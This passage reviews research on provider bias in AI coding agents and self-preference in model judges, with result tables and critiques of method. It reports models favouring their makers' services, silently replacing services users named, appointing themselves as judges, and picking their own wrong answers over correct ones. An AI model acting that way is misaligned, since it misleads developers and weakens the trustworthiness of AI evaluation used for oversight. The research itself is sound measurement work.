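The controls were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast Reasoning, whose makers do not own any of the service families in the test. These models chose Google's services 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of the time, an average of 28.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them 47.0% of the time, so its bias, measured as the difference from that average, was 18.8 percentage points. If Google's services were just the most popular, the controls would choose them often too, and subtracting their average would remove that effect.

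The tasks came from 20 situations in which a program needs a provider's service, such as file storage, speech transcription or password management. For "direct" coding, each model wrote 1,200 short programs, one at a time. For "agentic" coding, it built 200 projects of ten files each in OpenCode, a coding agent that none of the five affiliated companies makes. Four files in each project repeated tasks from direct coding, and the table compares the bias on those tasks in percentage points.

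| Model | Maker | Direct | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | – |
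| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | – |

In direct coding, six of the ten models were clearly biased towards their makers and two were clearly biased against them. Models from the same company could differ. Nova Pro favoured Amazon's services, while Nova-2 Lite chose Google's almost four times as often as Amazon's.

In agentic coding, all seven models that Catal and colleagues tested favoured their makers, and the bias grew for six of them. The harness had no connection to any of the five companies, so a model can prefer its maker even outside its maker's harness. In another study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 preferred OpenAI's SDK until it was run in Anthropic's harness. Catal and colleagues tested no Claude models, so the two studies had no models in common. A provider preference may come from training in some models and from the harness in others.

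The size of the bias depends on which models serve as controls, because the controls also favor some products over others. In the agentic projects, Grok chose Google's services 17.8% of the time and Mistral chose them 41.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them 48.5% of the time, which is 30.7 percentage points more than Grok but only 6.7 more than Mistral. Catal and colleagues recalculated the results with each possible combination of the three controls. The agentic bias stayed positive for all seven models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct bias ranged from −10.0 to +4.8.

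The measured bias also depends on which services count as the maker's own. Catal and colleagues grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, its longtime partner. When they counted only OpenAI's services, GPT-5.4 Mini's agentic bias fell from 18.2 to 15.0 points. Most of GPT-5.4's extra choices had gone to Microsoft's Azure, so its bias fell from 6.9 to 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

They also found almost no correlation between concentration and maker preference among the affiliated models (−0.015 in direct coding). Zhang and colleagues' index and this measure of bias therefore reflect different tendencies.

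### Why whole projects increase the bias

A model that plans ten files at once might choose one provider for all of them, which alone could explain why the percentages are higher for agents. To test this, Catal and colleagues asked three models to write all ten files in a single response, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for 43.2% of the four main files, compared with 79.0% when it worked as an agent. Nova Pro chose Amazon for 23.3%, compared with 70.0%. GPT-5.4 Mini changed little, from 37.9% to 43.5%. Planning the files together doesn't explain the increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro, but the test doesn't show which part of agentic work does.

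The choice of harness had a large effect in one case. Nova Pro's bias on plain requests fell from 51.0 points to 26.2 when it ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK instead of OpenCode. The switch made no reliable difference for the two OpenAI models. However, the Agents SDK is a general toolkit for running agents, not Codex, the harness that OpenAI ships.

Some prompts included a list of suitable services. In agentic coding, models chose their maker's service in 67.3% of cases when it came first on the list and in 30.2% when it came last. That difference of 37.1 points is larger than the agentic bias of every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Flash. List order cannot explain the bias, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same agentic bias when prompts contained no list.

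In direct coding, the average effect of listing order was small and not statistically significant, but this average combined opposite effects in different models. Granite chose IBM much more often when IBM was listed first, while Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini chose their makers' services more often when these were listed last. The direction of position bias also varied between models in tests of tools unconnected to their makers.

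The models rarely chose the maker's service when it was left off the list (0.7% of choices in agentic coding), even though the prompt allowed unlisted services. A company that writes the list for its agent can therefore strongly steer choices toward or away from the maker's service without changing the model.

### From one choice to a dependency

Catal and colleagues also looked at whether an early choice spreads through a project. The last four files in each project did different tasks from the main files, so they could have used other providers. In one system-log project, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all used Amazon to store the logs. The later files summarised incidents, translated messages, checked text for unsafe content and prepared text for search. Nova Pro used Amazon for all four tasks, while DeepSeek and Grok moved to other providers.

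This was typical of several affiliated models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, it also chose Google's services 90.3% of the time in the four later files. Some consistency is sensible, since a developer with one provider has fewer accounts, passwords and bills to manage. Catal and colleagues therefore compared the models with controls that had started with the same provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with that provider 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed barely more often than the controls.

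In another test, the experimenters wrote the first file themselves and gave it to three models. The later files used the same provider as the first 78.2% of the time when that provider was the model's maker, and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor. When a model switched providers, it chose its own maker's services in about three quarters of cases. Convenience can't explain the gap between 78.2% and 50.3%, because it would favour whichever provider the project already used.

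The study does not measure how much, if at all, these choices harm anyone. Replacing a text-summary service may take a few lines of code, while moving a database or a user account system can be a project in itself.

### Asking models to rank companies

Researchers can also look for provider preference in models' recommendations, without any code. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their own companies and competitors for uses such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. The models ranked their own companies' products about 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and the gap was largest for OpenAI's models.

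An average of 0.2 positions is equivalent to a model moving its company up one place in one of every five rankings. This effect is small compared with the near-total preference of Claude Code and Codex for their makers. The estimate also depends on how well benchmarks measure quality, because a model may rank a company higher for its reliability, price or outdated reputation.

Pinkowish avoided that difficulty in *Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends* by giving models vendor proposals that differed only in the company's name. Both OpenAI models favoured OpenAI, even when the prompt did not identify OpenAI as their maker. The result fits Dubash and Friedler's finding about OpenAI, and the experiment did not use any maker's harness.

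### Counting the tools agents pick

The research firm Amplifying has published larger counts of what coding agents recommend. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code 2,430 open questions across four sample projects, including which database to use and how to deploy the program. In some categories it nearly always chose the same product, such as GitHub Actions for automated testing and release (94% of cases) and Stripe for payments (91%). It also often wrote its own solution instead of picking a product.

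Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of how often it appears in training data. GitHub Actions' 94% share could mean that it suits these projects best, or that it appears more often in Claude's training data than its rivals do. Claude Code also sorted the answers into categories, which may have introduced errors.

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) gives somewhat more direct evidence on whether agents favor products their makers own. It counted 1,452 picks in five projects. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of answers about product-testing services. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never made it the main choice. For running JavaScript programs, Claude Code recommended Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63% of answers, and Codex did so in 13%.

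Gaps of this size also occurred for products that neither company owned, so these gaps may not reflect provider preference. Claude Code chose the messaging service Twilio in 59% of answers, while Codex chose it in 25%, a wider gap than for Statsig. Codex chose Cloudflare Workers in 49% of answers about one kind of hosting, while Claude Code chose it in 9%. The Bun result rests on only 30 answers from each agent, and one question asked for something faster than the current software, which may have favoured Bun. In the earlier count, Claude Code picked Bun as a package manager in 20% of cases, well behind the independent tool pnpm. Amplifying calls the gaps correlational and lists documentation and training data among the possible causes.

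*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, July 2026) found the clearest difference when it compared Claude Code with the coding agents of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. When asked which company's language model a program should use, Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. In English, the Chinese agents never made their own makers the main choice, and Moonshot's agent recommended Claude in 57% of its answers. In Chinese, each named its maker in about half its answers, but both named their competitor DeepSeek more often.

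Claude's merits or reputation may account for part of the 100%, since a competitor's agent often recommended Claude too. Ong and Vikati point out that the comparison can't separate the harness's effect from the model's, because each model ran in its own maker's harness. It does show that an agent can run in its maker's harness without always recommending its maker's products.

Amplifying has a commercial interest in this subject. It offers vendors information on where coding agents do and don't recommend their products, and it calls Claude Code a "gatekeeper" that vendors can't ignore. That is a reason to be cautious about its claims of market influence, which its counts don't measure. The firm does publish its sample sizes and many of its study's weaknesses, and other researchers could repeat its questions.

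### When a maker's default is reasonable

A coding agent needs some default, because few developers want to answer a question about every component. Someone who installs Claude Code may already have an Anthropic account and expect to use it. *The Quiet Bundling* says that it feels natural for a company's agent to use the company's tools, and takes no firm position on what companies should do.

Documentation is a better argument than loyalty for a coding agent to favor its maker's SDK. Anthropic warns in its skill file that parts of its interface changed in 2025 and 2026 and that Claude may remember outdated versions from training. In *Claude API skill now in CodeRabbit, JetBrains, Resolve AI, and Warp* (2026), Anthropic says the skill leads to fewer errors. If so, Claude Code has a practical reason to use the SDK it has current instructions for. But Anthropic created that advantage by choosing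 which instructions to include. If a harness included reference material for several companies' SDKs, the argument for using the maker's own would be much weaker.

Even a sensible default can mislead a developer who doesn't know about it. Anthropic publishes the skill file, but someone who asks for a summary feature is unlikely to read it first. Ong and Vikati could not see the system prompts of any of the three agents they compared. Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of the people they tested did not notice when a model had replaced one service with another in their code. An agent could state in its reply that it had chosen its maker's product and name an alternative, but none of these studies tested whether developers would then choose differently.

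Replacing a service that the user has already chosen is harder to justify than choosing one when the user hasn't. Zhang and colleagues found such replacements in 2.0% of 571,057 responses to prompts that contained code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%. On a set of prompts selected partly because they triggered replacements, an explicit instruction to keep the named service reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 33.4% to 7.4%. A general request to be fair and objective made replacements more common in all seven models. Developers who care which provider they use should therefore name it and check the code.

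Claude Code's 88% can be read more harshly than the experiment supports. The prompt included a claim that OpenAI's SDK was better, but no instruction to use it. Claude was also right to treat the benchmark figures as suspect, because the researchers had made them up. Codex accepted similar figures and switched, which is helpful when the figures are true, but a vendor could exploit this behavior by planting false ones. Neither result shows what the agents would do if a user asked for the competitor's product.

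Self-appointment is the hardest of these habits to defend. Current documentation may help Claude write a program that calls Claude, but it doesn't make Claude a better judge of a patent or a contract dispute. When Claude's own answers are among the candidates, appointing Claude as judge also lets it influence whether it wins. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a partial remedy that agents sometimes adopt, in which they don't grade their own model's answer but still grade its rivals. The rivals are then still scored by a competitor. The harm depends on how fairly a model judges when one of the answers is its own.

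## Judges compared with outside raters

Awuni and colleagues separated family preference from quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Researchers can test for self-preference in the same way, by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with the scores people or other models give that answer.

### Why a win rate misleads

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared six models' win rates under model judges and human voters, excluding ties. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models more than people did, so ordinary differences between model and human judgements could have produced the gaps.

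A judge's win rate for its own answers is hard to interpret without the rate human raters give those answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in comparisons of medical answers, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, while the small Qwen 3.8 27B did so only 18.8% of the time. The other judges also ranked Claude's answers first and Qwen's last, so these rates alone don't show that Claude favors itself more than Qwen does. Qwen still ranked its own answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

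### Quality, leniency, self and family

Spiliopoulou and colleagues, then at Amazon Web Services, used a regression to separate self-bias from the quality of the answers and each judge's general leniency. Nine models responded to 596 prompts, which were mostly questions and texts to summarise. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including completeness, correctness and helpfulness. The same nine models then rated all the answers by the same criteria. The regression describes each of their scores as a sum:

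judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × sibling + η + error

- α is a baseline common to all the scores.
- δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus a judge gives itself.
- "Sibling" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ is the family bonus. It is 0 for the judge's own answers, which keeps the two bonuses apart.
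- η adjusts for the quality being rated, since judges may be stricter than people about conciseness, say, than about correctness.

One of the researchers' simulations uses β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, with the other terms left out. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one by another model and 0.65 to its own. If the other model instead writes a much better answer, which people score at 0.8, the judge gives it 0.64, almost the same as the 0.65 it gives its own. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would then find no bias.

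### Which judges favoured themselves

Both GPT models in the study (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. The older Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such preference. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to the material provided), though people saw little difference between the models in faithfulness.

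GPT and Claude judges gave a family bonus to other models from their own company, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both older Claude models.

These bonuses are small. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bias was about 0.02. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also about 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could decide which scored higher.

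Some of the weaker results may be due to chance. Spiliopoulou and colleagues call a bonus significant if its 90% confidence interval excludes zero, and with nine self terms and four family terms, about one would pass that test by chance. Their standard errors also don't seem to account for many of the scores being for the same answer, which would make the intervals too narrow. The findings for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the most reliable, since they stayed significant when the researchers removed the weakest models' answers.

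The human scores are a bigger worry. All three raters agreed in 81% of cases, but most answers got high marks, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If GPT-4o scores its own answers higher for merits that the human raters missed, the regression will count the difference as self-bias.

The researchers tested this by replacing the human raters with judges from each model family in turn. They removed that family's answers and scores from the data and used its judges' average score to measure the quality of the other families' answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves. Controlling for answer length also made almost no difference.

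They also analysed an older data set whose judges were similar to those used in 2023. After adjusting for human ratings, both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 favoured their own answers, GPT-4 slightly more than Claude. The suspicion about both models was therefore probably right, but Zheng and colleagues had seen the larger gap in Claude, so the two analyses disagreed about which model favoured itself more.

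### Eight judges of medical answers

Ansari and colleagues used ranks instead of scores. They took 620 questions that American physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a medical search service, and had eight models answer each one. The models came in pairs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

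rank bias = average place from the seven outside judges − place from the answer's own author

First place is 1, so a positive number means that the author ranked the answer higher than the others did. Being generous to every answer doesn't raise a judge's number, because the judge can still put only one answer first.

Every judge had a positive rank bias, and the average was 1.22 places. The places in the table come from the published win rates and biases. A judge that beats all seven rivals is in place 1, and each loss moves it down one place.

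| Model | Place from outside judges | Place from itself | Rank bias | Own win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.81 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
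| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The most striking case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers near the top of the list when the other judges ranked them in the lower half. This matters because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarking, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

Claude Opus 5's result is harder to interpret. Outside judges gave it an average rank of 2.01, so it could rise by only about one place, and it rose by 0.97 when it judged itself. Its bias looks a third the size of Sol's, but it could hardly have risen further. We also can't tell whether it deserved the extra place, because the outside judges ranked it first overall too.

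The judges' scores and ranks give different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. This is probably because Terra scores all models harshly. Unlike the regression, which includes a leniency term, δ, the raw score comparison does not adjust for this, so Terra appears to underrate its own answers.

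The preference persisted across several changes to the test. When the judges ranked 100 sets of answers without any grading criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places, though Qwen 3.8 27B's was no longer distinguishable from zero. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations were the best of the eight after two turns and the worst after eight turns, but it placed them higher than the other judges did at every length.

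### Names and siblings

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues tested 200 of the questions with and without names, and the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Among the individual judges, only Claude Opus 5 showed a clear change. The judges must have been responding mostly to something in the text. Experiments with false names test the effect of the label more directly.

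Whatever the judges responded to, their siblings' answers seem to have had it too. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average mixes each judge's view of its own answer with its view of its sibling's, but the two published averages are enough to separate them. Let *a* be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, compared with the six judges from other families, and *b* the same for its sibling's answer. Then:

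(*a* + *b*) / 2 = 1.27

*a* − *b*/7 = 1.22

The second equation has the term *b*/7 because one of the seven outside judges is the sibling, which also scores the answer higher. The solution is *a* ≈ 1.39 and *b* ≈ 1.16, so these judges favoured a sibling's answer almost as much as their own. A style or taste shared within a family would explain that better than a judge's ability to recognise its own writing. The figure is an average over four families and may be much higher in some than in others.

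### Twelve judges of image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of comparison on models that can read images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 pictures. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

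The judges used the scale very differently, with DeepSeek-VL2 giving an average of 0.82 out of 1 and Molmo 0.49. To correct for this, Koyama and colleagues took each judge's average scores for the twelve caption writers, subtracted the judge's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that all the judges had the same leniency and spread. They then did the same for each writer across the twelve judges, which removed differences in caption quality. The resulting score measures how far a judge's opinion of one writer differs from the other judges' opinions. When the judge and the writer are the same model, this is its self-preference score.

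All twelve self-preference scores were positive, both with and without the reference captions. If the signs were random, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. With references, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score at 3.02, and Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o had the lowest at 0.49 and 0.55.

The signs of these scores are more informative than their sizes, because the second step divides by the amount of disagreement among the judges. A small advantage therefore looks large when the other judges agree closely. With twelve judges, the score cannot go much above 3.2, however many points the advantage is. Qwen2.5-VL's score is low partly because another judge, LLaVA-1.5, rated its captions extremely low, which widened the spread. Without LLaVA-1.5, the score nearly doubles to 0.93.

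Preferences also appeared between related models. Four of the twelve, from different developers, are built on a language model from the Qwen series. When these four judged one another, nine of the twelve results were favourable. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since a fair coin would land heads nine or more times in twelve tosses about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 clearly favoured its two successors, which reuse parts or data from the earlier models, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from rival companies, also favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared training data or similar standards may explain these preferences, but outsiders can't check this.

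In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it 1.000, the maximum. Gemini may favour its own captions, or it may have made the same mistake about the picture when judging.

Koyama and colleagues also combined five models into one judge, with weights fitted to human ratings. The combined judge's preference for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 when GPT-4o judged alone, but it requires running five models instead of one. It agreed with people slightly better than a GPT-4o judge did on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1 on a rank correlation scaled to 100) and somewhat worse on another (59.0 against 61.5). They chose this combination partly because it had the smallest bias of those they tried, so the reduction may be slightly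 overstated.

### Human work as the rival

In all these studies, the competing answers came from other models. The research group Epoch AI has instead compared models with its own staff, on tasks such as designing charts and planning research. Graders judge the models' work by the standards they would apply to an employee's, and a score of 100% means that a model could take over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October 2026 reached 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

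Tasks like these could show whether a judge prefers its own work to better work by a person. That might not be self-preference, because the judge may prefer any machine-written report to a person's. Telling the two apart would require the judge to rate another model's report too. Ansari and colleagues cite a medical study in which judges favoured machine-written answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and wording.

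A model may also fail to detect flaws in its own work. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer made a simple one. A model that misses clutter when drawing a chart may also miss it when comparing two.

### When the author and the outsiders disagree

A gap between two raters doesn't show which of them is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's rank bias of 2.94 would be the same whether Sol overrated its own answers or the seven other judges underrated them. If Sol's answers mentioned a drug interaction that the other models failed to recognize, Sol would be right to rank them higher, but it would still score as the most biased of the eight judges. A physician review could settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed theirs when they published.

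However, the eight judges can't all be right about themselves. The places in any ranking of eight answers add up to 36 (1 + 2 + … + 8), but the places that the judges gave their own answers, in the table above, add up to only 27.5. Whatever the true order is, and even if every outside judge is mistaken, the judges together put their own answers 8.5 places too high, an average of just over one place each. This average is slightly below the published 1.22 because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down, which makes the outside judges look harsher than they are. The sum doesn't show which judges ranked themselves too high, and one or two of them may be ranking themselves correctly.

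Errors that all the raters share are harder to detect because they cancel out. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that gain may reflect useful detail and some may reflect padding. If the author and the outside judges overrate padding equally, a padded answer ranks higher than it deserves but shows a rank bias of zero. Adding judges from more companies helps only if their preferences differ, and models trained on much the same text may have similar preferences. Human raters have weaknesses too, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression assumes that the judges share them. If a judge likes a certain style more than people do, and also writes in it, the regression will report that as self-preference. Questions with checkable answers, where available, avoid the need to decide whose preferences are correct.

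## Judges on tasks with checkable answers

Programs can check answers to mathematics problems, factual questions and coding tasks, so researchers can separate harmful self-preference from deserved self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own answer and that answer is correct. Only pairs with exactly one correct answer are informative, because when both answers are correct or both are wrong, the choice can only reflect something other than correctness, such as style.

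### Deserved and harmful choices

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series. Each judge answered 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge and a set of short programming tasks. It then compared its answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw no model names and judged every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

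The study's two main measures cover only the questions on which exactly one answer was correct:

deserved share = own correct answers chosen / all own answers chosen

harmful rate = own wrong answers chosen / all questions on which only the rival was correct

A judge can have a high deserved share and a high harmful rate at the same time. In a hypothetical example, a judge and its rival disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 90 of them. It chooses its own answer on 88 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. Its deserved share is 88/96, or 92%, and its harmful rate is 8/10, or 80%. The table shows the published percentages for six of the eleven judges, averaged over the seven rivals.

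| Judge | Mathematics: deserved | harmful | Facts: deserved | harmful | Code: deserved | harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 30.1 | 53.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 29.5 | 61.2 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 | 34.3 | 88.8 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5 | 56.9 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.7 | 71.0 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 89.6 | 50.2 |
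| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3 | 86.2 | 84.1 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 62.7 |

Stronger models chose themselves more often, and most of those choices were deserved. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen models were right more than 96% of the time when they chose their own answers, partly because they answer well. In the invented example, 90% of a judge's choices would be deserved even if it always chose itself without reading anything. The share of deserved choices also depends on the rival. When Qwen2.5-72B chose itself over GPT-4o on factual questions, only 45% of its choices were deserved.

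When the stronger models were wrong, they stuck to their answers more often than the weaker ones did. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. The trend was weaker for code. Chen, Wei and colleagues see this as a risk for AI oversight, because a capable judge could confidently dismiss correct work.

A judge may sometimes choose its own wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer 98% of the time when the correct answer came from Llama-3.2-1B, but only 27% of the time when the correct answer came from GPT-4o. A very small model can guess the right option and explain it badly, and a judge that doesn't know the answer may choose the one with the better explanation.

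The two measures are also not fully consistent. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B has a deserved share of 100% against Phi-3.5, meaning that it never chose a wrong answer of its own, but it also has a harmful rate of 100%, meaning that it always did. The researchers probably handled ties differently in the two calculations. Each measure can still be used to compare judges, but the two should not be combined.

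### Reasoning before the verdict

In these tests the judges gave their verdicts immediately. Chen, Wei and colleagues also let five of them reason step by step first, and tested five related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. On mathematics, the ordinary models wrote about 100 to 240 tokens before the verdict, and the reasoning models wrote about 800 to 1,500. The table shows the average harmful rate of the five judges in each condition.

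| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| Facts | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| Code | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner than the one with long reasoning, because the judges and their answers stayed the same. The long-reasoning judges were different models that had written their own answers, so the mistakes they could favor were also different.

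Reasoning helped least on factual questions, perhaps because a model can't work out a fact it doesn't know. On a mathematics problem, a judge that reasons can solve the problem again and notice an error. That would help it reject wrong answers from any model, so a lower harmful rate does not show that the judge has become less partial to its own answers.

### Gold judgments

Most work that model judges assess has no answer key. Two research groups have tried to control for quality on open-ended tasks by using other models in place of a key.

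Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a separate team, used a panel of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel's majority verdict on each pair of answers is the "gold judgment", and the bias score is a difference between two win rates:

gold-judgment score = judge's win rate according to itself − its win rate according to the panel

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0% and the panel gave it 54.5%. Qwen's score is therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly undervalued its own answers, although it seems to favour itself when its figure is compared only with Llama's.

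The score still depends partly on the quality of the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(*d* + *b*), where *d* is the quality gap between the answers, *b* is the judge's bias and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the answers are equally good, a bias of 0.4 raises the probability from 50% to 60%. If the judge's answer is much better, with *d* = 2, the same bias raises it only from 88% to 92%. A low score may therefore reflect a large quality gap rather than a small bias.

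The main finding was that larger models are less biased. When Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B judged their own and each other's answers to everyday requests from AlpacaEval, the 8B model had a bias score of 21.6 points and the 70B model had 0.4. Against a fixed rival, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Training a model to reason did not reliably reduce the bias, since two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored 4.8 and 0.6, while the ordinary model of the same size and series scored 2.6.

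This seems to contradict the finding that larger models have higher harmful rates, but the gold-judgment score covers all the questions, including those on which the judge's answer was better. It can be split into two parts:

score = (share of questions lost × rate of choosing its own answer on them) − (share won × rate of rejecting its own answer on them)

Suppose a strong model should lose 10% of the comparisons but chooses its own answer in 80% of those, and rejects its own answer in 5% of the comparisons it should win. Its score is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points. A weak model that should lose 90% of the comparisons and picks winners at random, with even odds, would score 45 − 5 = 40 points, although random choice favours neither answer. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score of 41.7 could come from similarly random choices.

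The panel can also be wrong. People agreed with it on 74 of 100 pairs, so its errors could be larger than many of the scores. The panel and the people reported nearly the same overall win rate for the stronger model (66% and 63%) because some of their disagreements cancelled out. Like the regression on human ratings, this method counts a judge's taste as bias whenever the outside raters don't share it.

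### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

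Each of the twenty then judged pairs that included its own answer, and pairs of equally good answers by two other models, one of which the researchers designated as the target. The judges saw both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same in both:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer − share of other pairs in which it chose the target

The next table shows six of the judges. The last column gives their accuracy on 100 easy pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other. The published differences can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

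| Judge | Own answer | Target | Bias | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight of the twenty judges were biased towards their own answers, nine against them, and three showed no clear bias. The bias scores of seven judges mean little, because those judges were right on fewer than 80% of the easy pairs, and four of them did little better than chance. Among the other thirteen, accuracy did not predict how biased a judge was. LongCat, which was best at picking the better answer, was also the most biased towards its own.

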